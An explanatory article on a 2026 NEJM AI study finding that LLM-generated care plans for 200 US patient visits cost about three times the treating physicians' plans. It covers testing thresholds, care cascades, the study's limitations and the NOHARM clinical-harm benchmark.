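# The 2026 study finding that AI chatbots order far more tests than doctors

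## When is a medical test worth ordering?

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems trained on text to produce text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which patients and doctors now ask what to do about a symptom. In October 2026, the journal *NEJM AI* published a study in which 24 LLMs wrote care plans for 200 real US patient visits. The tests and referrals in those plans cost about three times as much as those the treating physicians had chosen. Whether the difference reflects thoroughness or waste depends on when a test is worth ordering, which doctors and health economists had studied for decades before chatbots existed.

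### Test, treat or wait

A care plan sets out the tests, medicines, follow-up and referrals to specialists that a patient should have after a visit. For each complaint, the doctor can treat it at once, order a test first, refer the patient, or wait and ask the patient to come back if it persists. Waiting is often reasonable, because most minor complaints go away by themselves and within a few weeks it is clear which ones do not.

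*The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions* (van Bokhoven, Koch and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial in the Netherlands that compared ordering blood tests immediately with waiting four weeks. The 498 patients had gone to a general practitioner (GP) with tiredness, abdominal trouble, weight change, itch or aching muscles and joints, and the GP could not explain the complaint after taking a history and examining them. By a rough estimate, physical disease causes fewer than 5% of such complaints. GPs told to test immediately did so for 92% of patients. GPs told to wait tested about 15% at the first visit and, when patients came back a month later, ordered tests for only six of the 269 in the waiting groups. The trial is better evidence that waiting is practical than that it is safe, because the GPs left out anyone whose symptoms alarmed them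 and the researchers counted tests ordered, not diagnoses missed.

Waiting also depends on follow-up. *Identifying opportunities for shared decision-making through patients' and physicians' perceptions* draws on malpractice claims in which GPs defended waiting by pointing to the absence of alarm signs. Patients said they had not always been told when to come back, and that this had contributed to a late or missed diagnosis.

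### The testing rule

The rule of thumb is to order a test when the chance of disease, multiplied by the benefit of finding it, exceeds the test's cost and harms:

p × B > C + H

Here p is the probability that the patient has the disease, B is how much better off the patient will be if the doctor finds it now, C is the price of the test, and H is the harm the test does, including harm from false alarms. B, C and H must be in the same unit, such as money or days of healthy life.

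Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding a disease early is worth $20,000 to a patient who has it, and that the test costs $100 and does the equivalent of $50 in harm. For a patient with a 2% chance of the disease, the expected benefit is $400, so the test is worth ordering. For a patient with a 0.2% chance, the expected benefit is $40, so it is not. The break-even point is a 0.75% chance. Whether a test is necessary therefore depends on who is having it.

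A test has no benefit when its result would not change what the doctor does. A text from the National Academies Press gives the example of an exercise test in a patient who very probably already has the disease. The probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal result and 76% after a normal one, so the test doesn't help a doctor who would treat the patient at either probability.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) formally derived two cut-off probabilities of disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. A test is worth ordering only between the two. The cut-offs depend on how reliable and risky the test is and on what the treatment does. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it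 is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

The rule has weaknesses. The doctor has to estimate p, and one who overestimates it will order too many tests even when following the rule. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) found the bias described in its title. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan argues that the rule's standard derivation undervalues tests and leads to too few of them. The derivation treats a test as a yes or no with fixed accuracy, but many tests return a number, and the best cutoff between normal and abnormal depends on the patient's prior risk.

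### What a positive result means

A test's accuracy is described by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. If 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and 1% of them have the disease, the test would be expected to flag 9 of the 10 sick people and about 50 of the 990 healthy ones.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
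|---|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Do not have it | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Suppose 10 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease. The test finds nine of them, but it also flags about 50 healthy people because so many of the group are healthy, so only about 15% of the positive results are real. If 10% of the group had the disease, the same test would find 90 of 100 sick people and flag 45 of 900 healthy ones, and two thirds of the positives would be real. A doctor who takes a history and examines the patient before ordering a test can judge whether the patient belongs in the higher-risk group.

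A test can be worth ordering even when only a small share of its positive results are real. With the $20,000 benefit and the $100 price from above, nine early finds are worth $180,000 and 1,000 tests cost $100,000. The difference is $80,000, or about $1,600 for each of the roughly 50 false alarms. If the average false alarm does more harm than that, through scans, procedures and worry, the testing is a net loss.

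Blood panels, which measure many substances in one sample, produce false alarms for a different reason. The routine comprehensive metabolic panel measures 14 substances, including glucose, calcium and sodium, according to the Merck Manuals. The laboratory's normal range for each substance is usually the middle 95% of results from healthy people, according to Timbrell (2024) in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, so one healthy person in 20 falls outside it. If the results are independent, the chance that a healthy person has every value in range is 0.95 raised to the number of substances, which is 90% for two, 60% for ten and 49% for 14. About half of healthy people would therefore have at least one abnormal value on the comprehensive metabolic panel.

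Real panels put somewhat fewer people out of range than independent tests would, because some substances rise and fall together and their out-of-range values tend to occur in the same people. Kutsal Mergen and Karahan (2025), in *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods*, simulated two related iron measurements and found that the share of people with at least one value out of range fell from about 9.5% when the correlation was weak to about 7.7% when it was strong. Laboratories could also widen the ranges. Timbrell reports a proposal to use the middle 99.9%, which would cut the chance of at least one false result in ten tests from 40% to 1%, but more sick people would then get normal results.

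### Care cascades

A care cascade is the chain of further tests, visits and treatments that one unexpected result sets off. Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues (2019) measured such cascades nationally in *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram*. Some doctors order an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, before cataract surgery, although good evidence shows that routine testing beforehand does not make this low-risk eye operation safer. The researchers used insurance claims to follow 110,183 older Americans for 90 days. All had cataract surgery and no known heart disease, and 12,408 had an ECG before the operation.

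Sixteen percent of patients who had an ECG went on to at least one event that could belong to a cascade of follow-on care, most often another heart test or a visit to a cardiologist. Some of these events would have happened anyway, so the researchers subtracted the rate among patients without an ECG, which left between 5 and 11 extra events per 100 patients. Nationally, the ECGs cost about $3.3 million a year and the follow-on care up to $35 million.

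The second figure is less certain than the first. Care for patients who had an ECG also cost $1,707 more in total over the 90 days, three times what the cascade events account for, which suggests that these patients differed from the others in ways the adjustment missed. The size of a cascade also varies widely with the setting. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2020) looked at healthy older people who had routine tests at a yearly check-up. The extra care after an ECG cost about $10 per patient, excluding hospital stays, compared with as much as $565 in the cataract study, and the paper found no cascade after thyroid tests. *Low-Value Prostate-Specific Antigen Test for Prostate Cancer Screening* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2022) found $6 of follow-up for every $1 that insurers and patients spent on this blood test in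 men aged 70 and over, but total spending in the following year was no higher for men who had the test than for men who did not.

Much of the burden of testing is in appointments rather than money. *Added value and cascade effects of inflammatory marker tests* reports that in British general practice, 1,000 blood tests for inflammation produce 236 false positives, which lead to 710 extra GP appointments and 24 referrals over six months.

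Cascades sometimes find something important and treatable. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 US internists, doctors of general adult medicine. Ninety-one per cent had seen a cascade with such a finding, and 94% had seen one without. The doctors saw cascades without such a finding more often, with 31% seeing one at least monthly, compared with 15% for the useful kind.

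### Low-value care and Medicare prices

Low-value care means tests or treatments whose expected benefit to the patient does not justify their harms and cost, such as an ECG before a cataract operation. In 2012 US medical societies began Choosing Wisely, a campaign against such care in which each society lists tests and treatments in its own field that are usually unnecessary. The campaign grew from 45 recommendations to more than 600 in nine years, but BenefitsPRO's *Reducing low value care awareness education efforts need to evolve* (2021) rates the progress in cutting use and spending as "modest at best". For example, *Variability and Costs of Low-Value Preoperative Testing for Cataract Surgery* covers 69,070 operations in the health system for US military veterans, and almost half of them came after at least one low-value test, despite the campaign's advice. The lists have since supplied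 test cases for AI systems.

Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, estimated spending on low-value care in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They searched claims from 2018 to 2020 for 47 low-value services and scaled the result up to everyone in the programme. Medicare spent $3.6 billion a year on these services and patients paid another $800 million, or about $67 in total per person enrolled. Five screening services that a federal expert panel advises against made up 59% of the total. The estimate probably understates waste because it leaves out cascades of follow-up care and all other low-value services. However, it may overstate the potential savings, since the researchers expect some doctors to relabel a scan or order a different one instead.

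Medicare rates are the prices Medicare pays for each service. In the check-up study, the 2014 rates averaged $23.11 for an ECG, $22.93 for a thyroid test and $4.03 for a urine test. Researchers often use Medicare rates as a common price list because US hospitals and insurers settle on very different prices for the same service. When the same prices are applied to everyone's orders, a difference in the totals reflects a difference in what was ordered. Some patients and insurers would pay different amounts. For example, the savings calculation in *Effect of a Digital Health Exercise Program* assumes that private insurers pay 2.05 times the Medicare rate for a spinal operation.

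### Defensive medicine and missed tests

One reason doctors order tests that fail the rule is defensive medicine, which is care ordered mainly to protect the doctor against blame or a lawsuit. *Collateral Victims of Defensive Medical Practice*, a 2023 review by Cernega, Meleșcanu Imre and colleagues, cites a 2003 survey of 824 doctors in Pennsylvania in which 93% admitted to practising defensively and 43% to using scans when circumstances did not require them. In a British survey ten years later, 78% admitted to practising defensively. These surveys record doctors' accounts of their own motives, and they do not show how many fewer tests doctors would order if there were no lawsuits. When the US internists explained why they had followed up their last unexpected finding, 31% named fear of a lawsuit among their reasons, while 59% said the finding looked important.

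Doctors also make the opposite mistake, an error of omission, when they fail to recommend something the patient needs. *Managing laboratory test ordering* points out that a test nobody orders can mean a missed diagnosis or a chronic disease that goes unmonitored. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) built an algorithm to predict each patient's risk of a heart attack, compared its predictions with doctors' decisions to test, and checked what happened to the patients. They found that doctors made both mistakes, testing people at predictably low risk, who gained nothing from it, and leaving people at predictably high risk untested.

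Fear of lawsuits or a wish for fees would lead doctors to test too much, so neither easily explains why they also test too little. Mullainathan and Obermeyer attribute both errors to poor judgement. They argue that doctors use too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. A policy that only made doctors order fewer tests could therefore remove some that high-risk patients need, and a doctor who orders few tests has not necessarily chosen the right ones.

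## What did the study do, and what did it find?

*Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by Large Language Models versus Treating Physicians*, published in *NEJM AI*, compared AI systems' care plans with those of the doctors who had seen the patients. The lead author, Dvir Aran, works at the Technion in Israel. The other five authors are Ittai Many, Anthony Nguyen, Daniel Yang, Shahar Shelly and Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert, a professor of health policy at Stanford University. Nobody had systematically measured the cost of chatbot-recommended care before this study, according to the university's own account of the work, Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026).

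The paper appeared in October 2026 and is article AIoa2600537 in the journal's November issue. The trade publication TechTarget covered it on 27 October in *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Two days later, Xi (2026) published a summary for doctors, *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*. Stanford published its account on 4 November, and by 17 November the Spanish medical publication Redacción Médica had covered the study in *La incertidumbre que el algoritmo no puede manejar* (2026). Other researchers also cited the result that month, including Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) in *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of the mental health advice that language models give. They put the cost of AI-recommended care at about three times that of treating physicians' care.

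### How the researchers made the comparison

The researchers started with 200 notes from outpatient and emergency department visits in the United States. The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection of notes written by practising clinicians, and contained no details that would identify the patients.

A doctor's note usually records why the patient came, the medical history and the examination findings, and then sets out a plan. The researchers gave each AI system the presenting information, had it write its own plan, and compared that plan with the doctor's. The systems worked only from this written record and never saw the patient, a limitation noted in Hi-News.ru's Russian report on the study, *Нейросети советуют больше анализов, чем врачи. В чём подвох?* (2026).

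Twenty of the 24 systems were general-purpose LLMs, and the other four were built for medicine. Stanford Health Policy and TechTarget report the results by group without naming the products. If each system produced one plan per visit, the study compared 4,800 AI plans with 200 plans from doctors.

Next, the researchers used separate LLMs to pick out the orders in both sets of plans and priced every test and referral at 2026 Medicare rates. They counted new medicines but did not price them, as Hi-News.ru points out. The dollar figures are therefore estimates. Nobody carried out the AI plans or received a bill for them, and the totals leave out anything a specialist might have ordered after a referral.

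Suppose a doctor recommends a new painkiller to a patient with a sore shoulder and asks the patient to come back in a month if the shoulder still hurts. In this example, which uses invented prices, the doctor's plan costs $0. An AI plan with the same painkiller plus $60 of blood tests, a $30 X-ray and a $130 referral to a bone specialist costs $220. Dividing $220 by $0 gives no meaningful ratio, so a figure such as "three times" has to compare average costs across all the visits.

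### What the plans cost

The general-purpose systems' plans cost an average of $314 per visit, 3.2 times as much as the doctors' plans, which cost $97. Some coverage gives $314 as the average for all 24 systems, but TechTarget and Hi-News.ru report it for the 20 general-purpose ones.

Tests and referrals contributed almost equally to the gap. According to TechTarget, tests cost $176 per visit in the AI plans and $71 in the doctors' plans. Yesil (2026), in *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors*, a short article by a doctor who works on medical AI, puts the extra cost at $105 for tests and $111 for referrals. In the table, which combines these figures, the two referral costs are the totals minus the test costs, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

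| Average per visit | Doctors | General-purpose LLMs | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | $71 | $176 | $105 | 2.5 |
| Referrals | about $26 | about $138 | $111 | about 5 |
| Tests and referrals | $97 | $314 | $216 | 3.2 |
| New medicines (not priced) | 0.59 | 1.14 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

The "three times" figure is for the cost of tests and referrals combined. The systems' tests alone cost about two and a half times as much as the doctors', and their referrals cost about five times as much. Doctors spent little on referrals, so the increase in dollars was about the same for referrals as for tests. These ratios don't show how many more tests the systems recommended, because one scan can cost as much as many blood tests.

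Reports of the study differ on some of these figures. Yesil gives the breakdown correctly but, in a list of key findings, attributes the whole $216 to diagnostic orders, which is about twice the true figure for tests. For medicines, Yesil's averages of 1.14 and 0.59 per visit agree with the "nearly twice as many" in Stanford Health Policy's account. TechTarget, however, reports that the systems recommended prescriptions and referrals "two to five times more than physicians". This phrase most likely combines two results, about twice as many medicines and about five times as many referrals, which would make it consistent with the other two reports.

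Average costs varied widely among the systems, from $209 per visit for the cheapest to $599 for the most expensive, or 2.2 to 6.2 times the doctors' average. Without the most expensive system, the average for the other 19 general-purpose systems would still be about $299, or 3.1 times the doctors' average, so that one system does not explain the overall result.

Plans from the four medical systems cost 2.7 to 3.5 times as much as the doctors' plans, according to Yesil, or roughly $260 to $340 per visit. The general-purpose systems averaged 3.2 times as much, so building a system for medicine did not make its plans noticeably cheaper, though four systems are too few to show what medical training does in general. The cheapest and most expensive of the 24 systems, at $209 and $599 per visit, must have been general-purpose ones because both figures fall outside the medical systems' range. When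 the researchers told systems to limit spending, the gap with the doctors narrowed but did not close.

### Visits where the doctor ordered no tests

Much of the extra testing came at visits where the doctor had ordered none. Doctors ordered no diagnostic tests at 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%). The AI systems ordered tests at 45% to 79% of those visits, according to TechTarget.

Each of the 24 AI systems added tests at some of the 133 visits and agreed with the doctor at the others. Based on the percentages, a system at the bottom of the range added tests at about 60 visits, and one at the top at about 105. Stanford Health Policy's statement that "in those visits every AI system recommended testing", and similar sentences from Yesil and Hi-News.ru, could be misread to mean that all 24 systems recommended tests for all 133 patients.

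The systems often proposed much the same set of blood tests, which TechTarget describes as a "reflexive screening panel". The most common were:

- a complete blood count, which measures red cells, white cells and platelets
- a comprehensive metabolic panel, the set of 14 substances described earlier
- haemoglobin A1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months and is used to detect diabetes
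- thyroid-stimulating hormone, which can reveal an overactive or underactive thyroid
- a lipid panel, which measures cholesterol and other fats in the blood

Together these tests check for several common conditions, regardless of why the patient came in. Under the testing rule, each test would instead be judged by that patient's own risk. A panel this broad is likely to produce false alarms.

The blood panel was the most common addition, but it probably does not account for most of the extra cost. An average excess of $105 for tests comes to $21,000 over 200 visits. If a system added tests at 62% (the middle of the reported range) of the visits where the doctor had ordered none, and all the extra cost came from those additions, it would have added about $255 at each of those visits. Thyroid tests averaged $22.93 in the 2014 Medicare prices given earlier, so even five blood tests at that price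 would cost only about $115. The systems therefore probably also recommended some scans or other expensive tests, or added to the doctors' orders at the 67 visits where the doctor had ordered tests.

Doctors ordered an average of $71 of tests per visit, but they ordered tests at only 67 of the 200 visits. At those 67 visits, they ordered about $212 of tests on average, which is more than the AI systems' average of $176 across all visits. The doctors' overall average was low mainly because they ordered no tests at most visits. The two groups differed more in how often they ordered tests than in how much a typical work-up cost.

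### What the authors concluded

Aran and his co-authors wrote that the AI recommendations resembled defensive medicine. The comparison applies to the pattern of orders, because the study priced care plans but did not test why the systems produced them. In comments published by Stanford Health Policy, Goldhaber-Fiebert said that today's systems "default to order more" and that widely following their advice would add substantial cost to the health system. Aran said the systems offer "suggestions, not plans of care", and that the next advance should be systems "that know what is enough".

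The authors noted that some AI plans caught orders the doctor had missed, and they did not conclude that doctors should stop using AI. In the passage quoted by TechTarget, they argued that the value of clinical AI "depends on how it is deployed" and that a clinician who has seen the patient must make the final decision. They warned that using the systems without such a clinician "could carry the full excess we measured", which was $216 per visit for the general-purpose systems. The study measured what the systems recommended on their own, so it does not show how much of that excess would remain after a doctor reviewed the plan.

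## Does the gap mean that the extra tests were unnecessary?

The price gap would measure waste only if the researchers had compared the two sets of plans fairly and the doctor's plan was the right one. Even in a fair comparison, a careful AI system would look wasteful next to a doctor who carelessly ordered too few tests.

### What the doctor knew and the AI did not

A doctor sees how the patient walks in and how ill they look, and little of this reaches the note. Someone who has only the note may therefore order more tests than the doctor, even if both use the same threshold for testing. In the earlier example, a test was worth ordering if the chance of disease was above 0.75%. Suppose that 1% of patients with similar notes have the disease, but a doctor who examines one of them can tell that this patient's chance is nearer 0.3%. The doctor skips the test and the AI system orders it, and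 both have followed the rule. So some of the gap probably reflects missing information rather than a preference for testing. A patient who asks a chatbot directly would face the same problem, since the chatbot can't examine them either.

The doctor also chooses which facts go in the note. A doctor who has settled on a muscle strain mostly writes down what supports that diagnosis, which should steer an AI system towards the same conclusion and make the gap smaller. But missing facts can also make the gap bigger. If the doctor did not mention that the patient had normal blood tests last month, the system may well recommend them again.

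### Orders that went missing and orders that were only suggestions

Some of the doctors' orders may never have reached the written plan. Emergency nurses often take blood or run an ECG before the doctor arrives, so the note may give the result as a finding and never list the order. Doctors also enter orders on a computer or tell a colleague, whereas an AI system can only write them in its text. Any unrecorded orders would make the doctors' testing look cheaper than it was. Because the researchers compared all 24 systems with the same 200 doctors' plans, those omissions would inflate the cost gap for every system, so the agreement among the systems is weaker evidence of a real gap than it seems.

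Any error in the AI total is likely to be an overcount. A chatbot's plan may suggest that the doctor "consider" a thyroid test if the tiredness persists, and a doctor who took that advice might order nothing for a month. If the researchers priced such suggestions as firm orders, the AI total is too high.

Both errors inflate the gap. The table shows how the ratio of 3.2 would change if the errors were large. It gives the size of each error as a share of the dollar total.

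| | No AI orders were mere suggestions | A quarter were | Half were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors recorded all their orders | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Doctors left out a quarter | 2.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Doctors left out half | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The gap would disappear only if both errors were close to 50%, which seems unlikely. Errors of 25% are more plausible, and they would reduce the ratio from three to almost two.

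LLMs extracted the orders, which is another source of error. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* tested models on clinic notes for 100 patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that often scar the lungs. The best model answered 97.5% of yes-or-no questions about the notes correctly, and three specialist doctors averaged 96.2%. Finding every order in a plan and matching it to a price is harder than answering yes or no, but random errors of a few per cent could not produce added tests at 45% to 79% of the visits where doctors had ordered none. Errors that mostly affect the doctors' notes would matter more, because an LLM that reads an AI system's tidy list correctly but misses abbreviations in a doctor's hurried note would widen the measured gap.

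A few expensive orders can also raise an average. A system that recommends a $2,000 work-up at ten of the 200 visits adds $100 to its average cost per visit. Such orders could raise or lower the ratio, because the doctors' $97 also depends on a minority of visits. The share of visits with added tests doesn't depend on prices, so it is more reliable evidence of a difference than the dollar ratio.

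### Where the notes came from

All 200 notes came from MTSamples, a website of sample reports for medical transcriptionists, who type up what doctors dictate. It holds about 5,000 reports in some 40 specialties. People contributed them as examples to learn from, so they are not a random sample of American medicine. They can show that doctors and AI systems differ on the same cases, but not how big the difference would be at an average clinic. Most of the extra testing came from visits where the doctor ordered no tests, and the share of such visits depends heavily on which notes went into the sample.

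The collection dates back to the 2000s, and changes in medicine since then could affect the gap in either direction. The American Diabetes Association adopted haemoglobin A1c as a way to diagnose diabetes only in 2010. A doctor writing before then would have had little reason to order it for a patient without known diabetes, whereas an AI system in 2026 might, which would inflate the gap. But the older plans may also include tests that a doctor today would skip, since the Choosing Wisely campaign against unnecessary tests began in 2012, and that would reduce the gap.

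Some of these notes were very probably in the AI systems' training data. Anyone can read MTSamples online, popular public datasets include copies, and developers train LLMs on text from the web. A system that had memorised a note might repeat the doctor's plan. This would tend to shrink the gap, so the systems might have differed more from the doctors on patients whose notes were not in that data.

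### What Medicare prices do to the result

The dollar figures apply only at Medicare prices. If a private insurer paid twice the Medicare rate for everything, the averages would be $628 for the general-purpose systems and $194 for the doctors. The gap would double, but the ratio would stay at 3.2.

The ratio changes only if the mark-up differs between services. Doubling the price of tests alone would lower it to about 2.9. Doubling the price of referrals alone would raise it to about 3.7, because referrals made up a larger share of the cost of the AI plans than of the doctors' plans.

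The dollar gap is probably too small because it leaves out prices for new medicines and for tests that a specialist would later order. But the study also did not price return visits, which could narrow the gap, since a doctor who orders nothing and asks the patient to come back may be adding a paid visit. In the Dutch trial of waiting, GPs rarely ordered tests when patients returned, so the missing cost is probably just the visit itself.

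### The authors' checks

The study's design addresses some of these problems. It tested 24 systems, so the gap is not a quirk of one product. Separate LLMs collected the orders, which makes it less likely that a system's reading of its own plan biased the results in its favor. The gap also remained when prompts asked for low spending, so it does not depend on one choice of words.

None of this corrects for any orders missing from the doctors' side of the comparison, which would bias every result in the same direction. The most direct check would be for doctors to list the orders in a sample of the notes and plans by hand and compare their lists with the LLMs'. Neither TechTarget nor Stanford Health Policy mentions such a check.

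The study's known weaknesses probably exaggerate the ratio somewhat, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference. The chatbots do seem to order more tests than doctors.

### When the AI caught something the doctor missed

There is a good case for comparing AI systems with practising doctors, since most patients who don't use a chatbot will see an ordinary doctor rather than a perfect one. Yesil cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* article for the view that evaluations of clinical AI should use actual human practice as the benchmark, not an abstract ideal. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors both order needless tests and fail to order needed ones, so a plan that differs from the doctor's may be better or worse.

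Some of the AI plans were better in at least one respect. According to TechTarget, nearly a fifth agreed with clinical guidelines and included a test or other order that the doctor had left out. The article doesn't specify who judged this or which guidelines they used. Both matter because medical societies sometimes disagree about how much testing a patient needs, and a doctor may have had a good reason for departing from a guideline but not recorded it in the note.

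The other four fifths of plans weren't necessarily wasteful, since many of the doctors' plans presumably had nothing missing for an AI system to catch. But a single plan can catch an overdue kidney test and also add a thyroid test, a cholesterol test and a referral that the patient doesn't need, so it doesn't follow that a fifth of the extra spending was justified.

The general-purpose systems added $216 per visit, and a little under one plan in five caught something, so they recommended about $1,100 of extra care for each plan with a catch. By the testing rule, the extra care is worthwhile if the average catch's value to the patient exceeds $1,100 plus the harm from false alarms in the other plans. Finding a treatable cancer early would easily meet that threshold, but catching an overdue cholesterol test in a healthy 30-year-old probably would not. The published share doesn't distinguish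 between these kinds of catch.

### A benchmark built around harm

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) uses a different standard, the judgement of a panel of specialists. ARISE, a team led by physician researchers at Stanford and Harvard, developed it. Doximity, whose AI product the team ranked, says that more than 50 researchers contributed and that participants included 29 board-certified physicians.

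The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question about a patient, and the specialist reads the records and writes back. The team narrowed 4,356 consultations to 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Doctors changed incidental details so that nobody could recognise the patients. Specialists then chose ten variations of each case, such as one with an extra past illness, that should not alter the right advice. This gave 1,100 tasks in all.

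To build the answer key, the team asked eight LLMs for good and bad ideas about each case. They merged the 17,278 replies into 4,249 distinct actions, including tests, medicines, referrals and follow-up. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | When it counts as harm | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
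| 7 to 9 | The plan should include it | The system leaves it out | 7 mild, 8 moderate, 9 severe |
| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Never | None |
| 1 to 3 | The plan should not include it | The system recommends it | 3 mild, 2 moderate, 1 severe |

For a simple urinary infection, the appropriate actions include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice about when to come back, while advanced scans and opioid painkillers are inappropriate. The three raters usually gave similar scores, within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe.

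An LLM grader finds the actions in each system's written plan and matches them to the list. The team checked it against 1,410 judgements by three physicians. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the grader's agreement with the physicians was 0.80, against 0.78 among the physicians themselves. LLMs did a similar job in the *NEJM AI* study, so this result makes large random extraction errors there less likely.

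The developers also released 30% of the cases and kept 70% private. To show the risk of making test cases public, they deliberately trained a small model on the public ones. It scored almost perfectly on those and clearly worse on the rest. None of the systems in the main comparison showed that pattern. MTSamples has no private portion, so nobody can run the same check on it.

### How the systems did

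The latest version of NOHARM covers 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following the systems' advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were errors of omission.

The clinical tools as a group did better than the general-purpose models, whereas in the *NEJM AI* study the medical systems' plans were about as expensive as the other AI systems'. Doximity says its tool, Doximity Ask, outperformed its rival OpenEvidence, as well as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. The company was advertising its own product, but the ranking comes from the independent team.

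The figures in PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* are for older systems and come from an earlier version of the benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the latest results.

| System, earlier version | Severe errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.8 |
| AMBOSS LiSA 1.0 (a clinical tool) | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.1 |
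| GPT-5 | 14.5 |

One case in the latest version shows that an order that looks routine can be right. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, had a severe reaction to an infusion of her immunotherapy drug. She wanted to continue, and her next dose was two weeks away. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it, contacting her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist. It also recommended a complete blood count and a comprehensive metabolic panel, two of the tests that the AI systems in the *NEJM AI* study recommended so often. The grader found no errors in this plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the infusion, more slowly and with protective medicines, and the developers present its plan as the weaker one.

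In the study, 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for six cases each, and even those with AI help scored below many of the AI systems working alone. By the specialists' standard, an ordinary doctor's plan can leave out things the patient needs. But the specialists worked mainly at academic medical centres, and a doctor in a small practice might reasonably consider some of their additions optional.

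### Why omissions complicate restraint

A system that recommended nothing would have been the cheapest in the *NEJM AI* comparison, at $0 per visit. NOHARM's developers scored that approach as a reference point, and it had more potential for harm than any of the LLMs. Telling a system to order fewer tests is therefore safe only if it drops just the tests that a patient doesn't need.

There is some evidence that avoiding unnecessary recommendations and making necessary ones are separate abilities. The earlier version of NOHARM scored restraint, safety and completeness individually. PPC Land reports that larger models and those better at reasoning showed more restraint, but that neither size nor reasoning ability predicted greater safety or completeness.

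Omissions also vary with the subject. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark, scores the harm from what a model leaves out from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 2 or less in ten "Golden Hour" scenarios, and 0 in five of them. In one scenario about harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour less dangerous without requiring the person to stop, it scored the maximum of 4, while four of the other five models scored 1. An average across all subjects would not show that failure.

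NOHARM does not prove that LLMs order too few tests, though. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, and the grader often counted an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. A system could recommend an unnecessary thyroid panel and, in the same plan, leave out which symptoms mean the patient should go to hospital. One study could then correctly find that the system orders too many tests while the other correctly finds that its plans are incomplete.

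The patients also differed. In NOHARM, a primary care doctor had already found each case puzzling enough to ask a specialist about it, so a plan could miss more. NOHARM's developers caution that their findings may not apply to straightforward primary care visits. In the *NEJM AI* sample, doctors thought two thirds of the visits needed no tests.

The benchmark is also poor at detecting waste. The developers told the raters to judge medical harm to the patient and ignore money, and many wasteful actions fell in the uncertain band. The main score combines the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of the appropriate actions that it recommended. A severe error weighs 24 times as much as a mild one, and uncertain actions carry only a one-third weight, so a few needless blood tests lower a system's score only slightly. The developers checked whether long answers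 scored better simply by listing more, and a penalty for length barely changed the ranking. But a system could still do well on NOHARM while recommending a good deal of wasteful care.

### Evidence that would settle it

Blinded expert review of each order would be the quickest improvement. Researchers could take the 200 *NEJM AI* visits, mix the doctors' orders with the AI systems', hide who proposed each one, and ask a panel to rate them on NOHARM's scale. Adding up the Medicare prices in each rating band would show how much of the $216 was appropriate, uncertain or harmful. But NOHARM needed 12,747 ratings for 100 cases, so 200 visits with as many options each would need about 25,000.

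Experts have biases too. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, expert evaluators compared answers from LLMs with answers from local doctors and nurses, and seemed to prefer the LLMs' fuller, more structured replies. The general practitioners averaged 4.02 out of 5 for leaving out irrelevant content, but only 3.38 for including everything important. A panel with the same preference would tend to approve extra tests. Hiding which plans came from the AI would not fully prevent this if the raters saw whole plans, because the longer plan would usually be the AI's. Rating one order at a time avoids that problem. Experts also disagree about some tests, so no panel can give a firm answer on those. Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports that AI models do poorly on the same questions.

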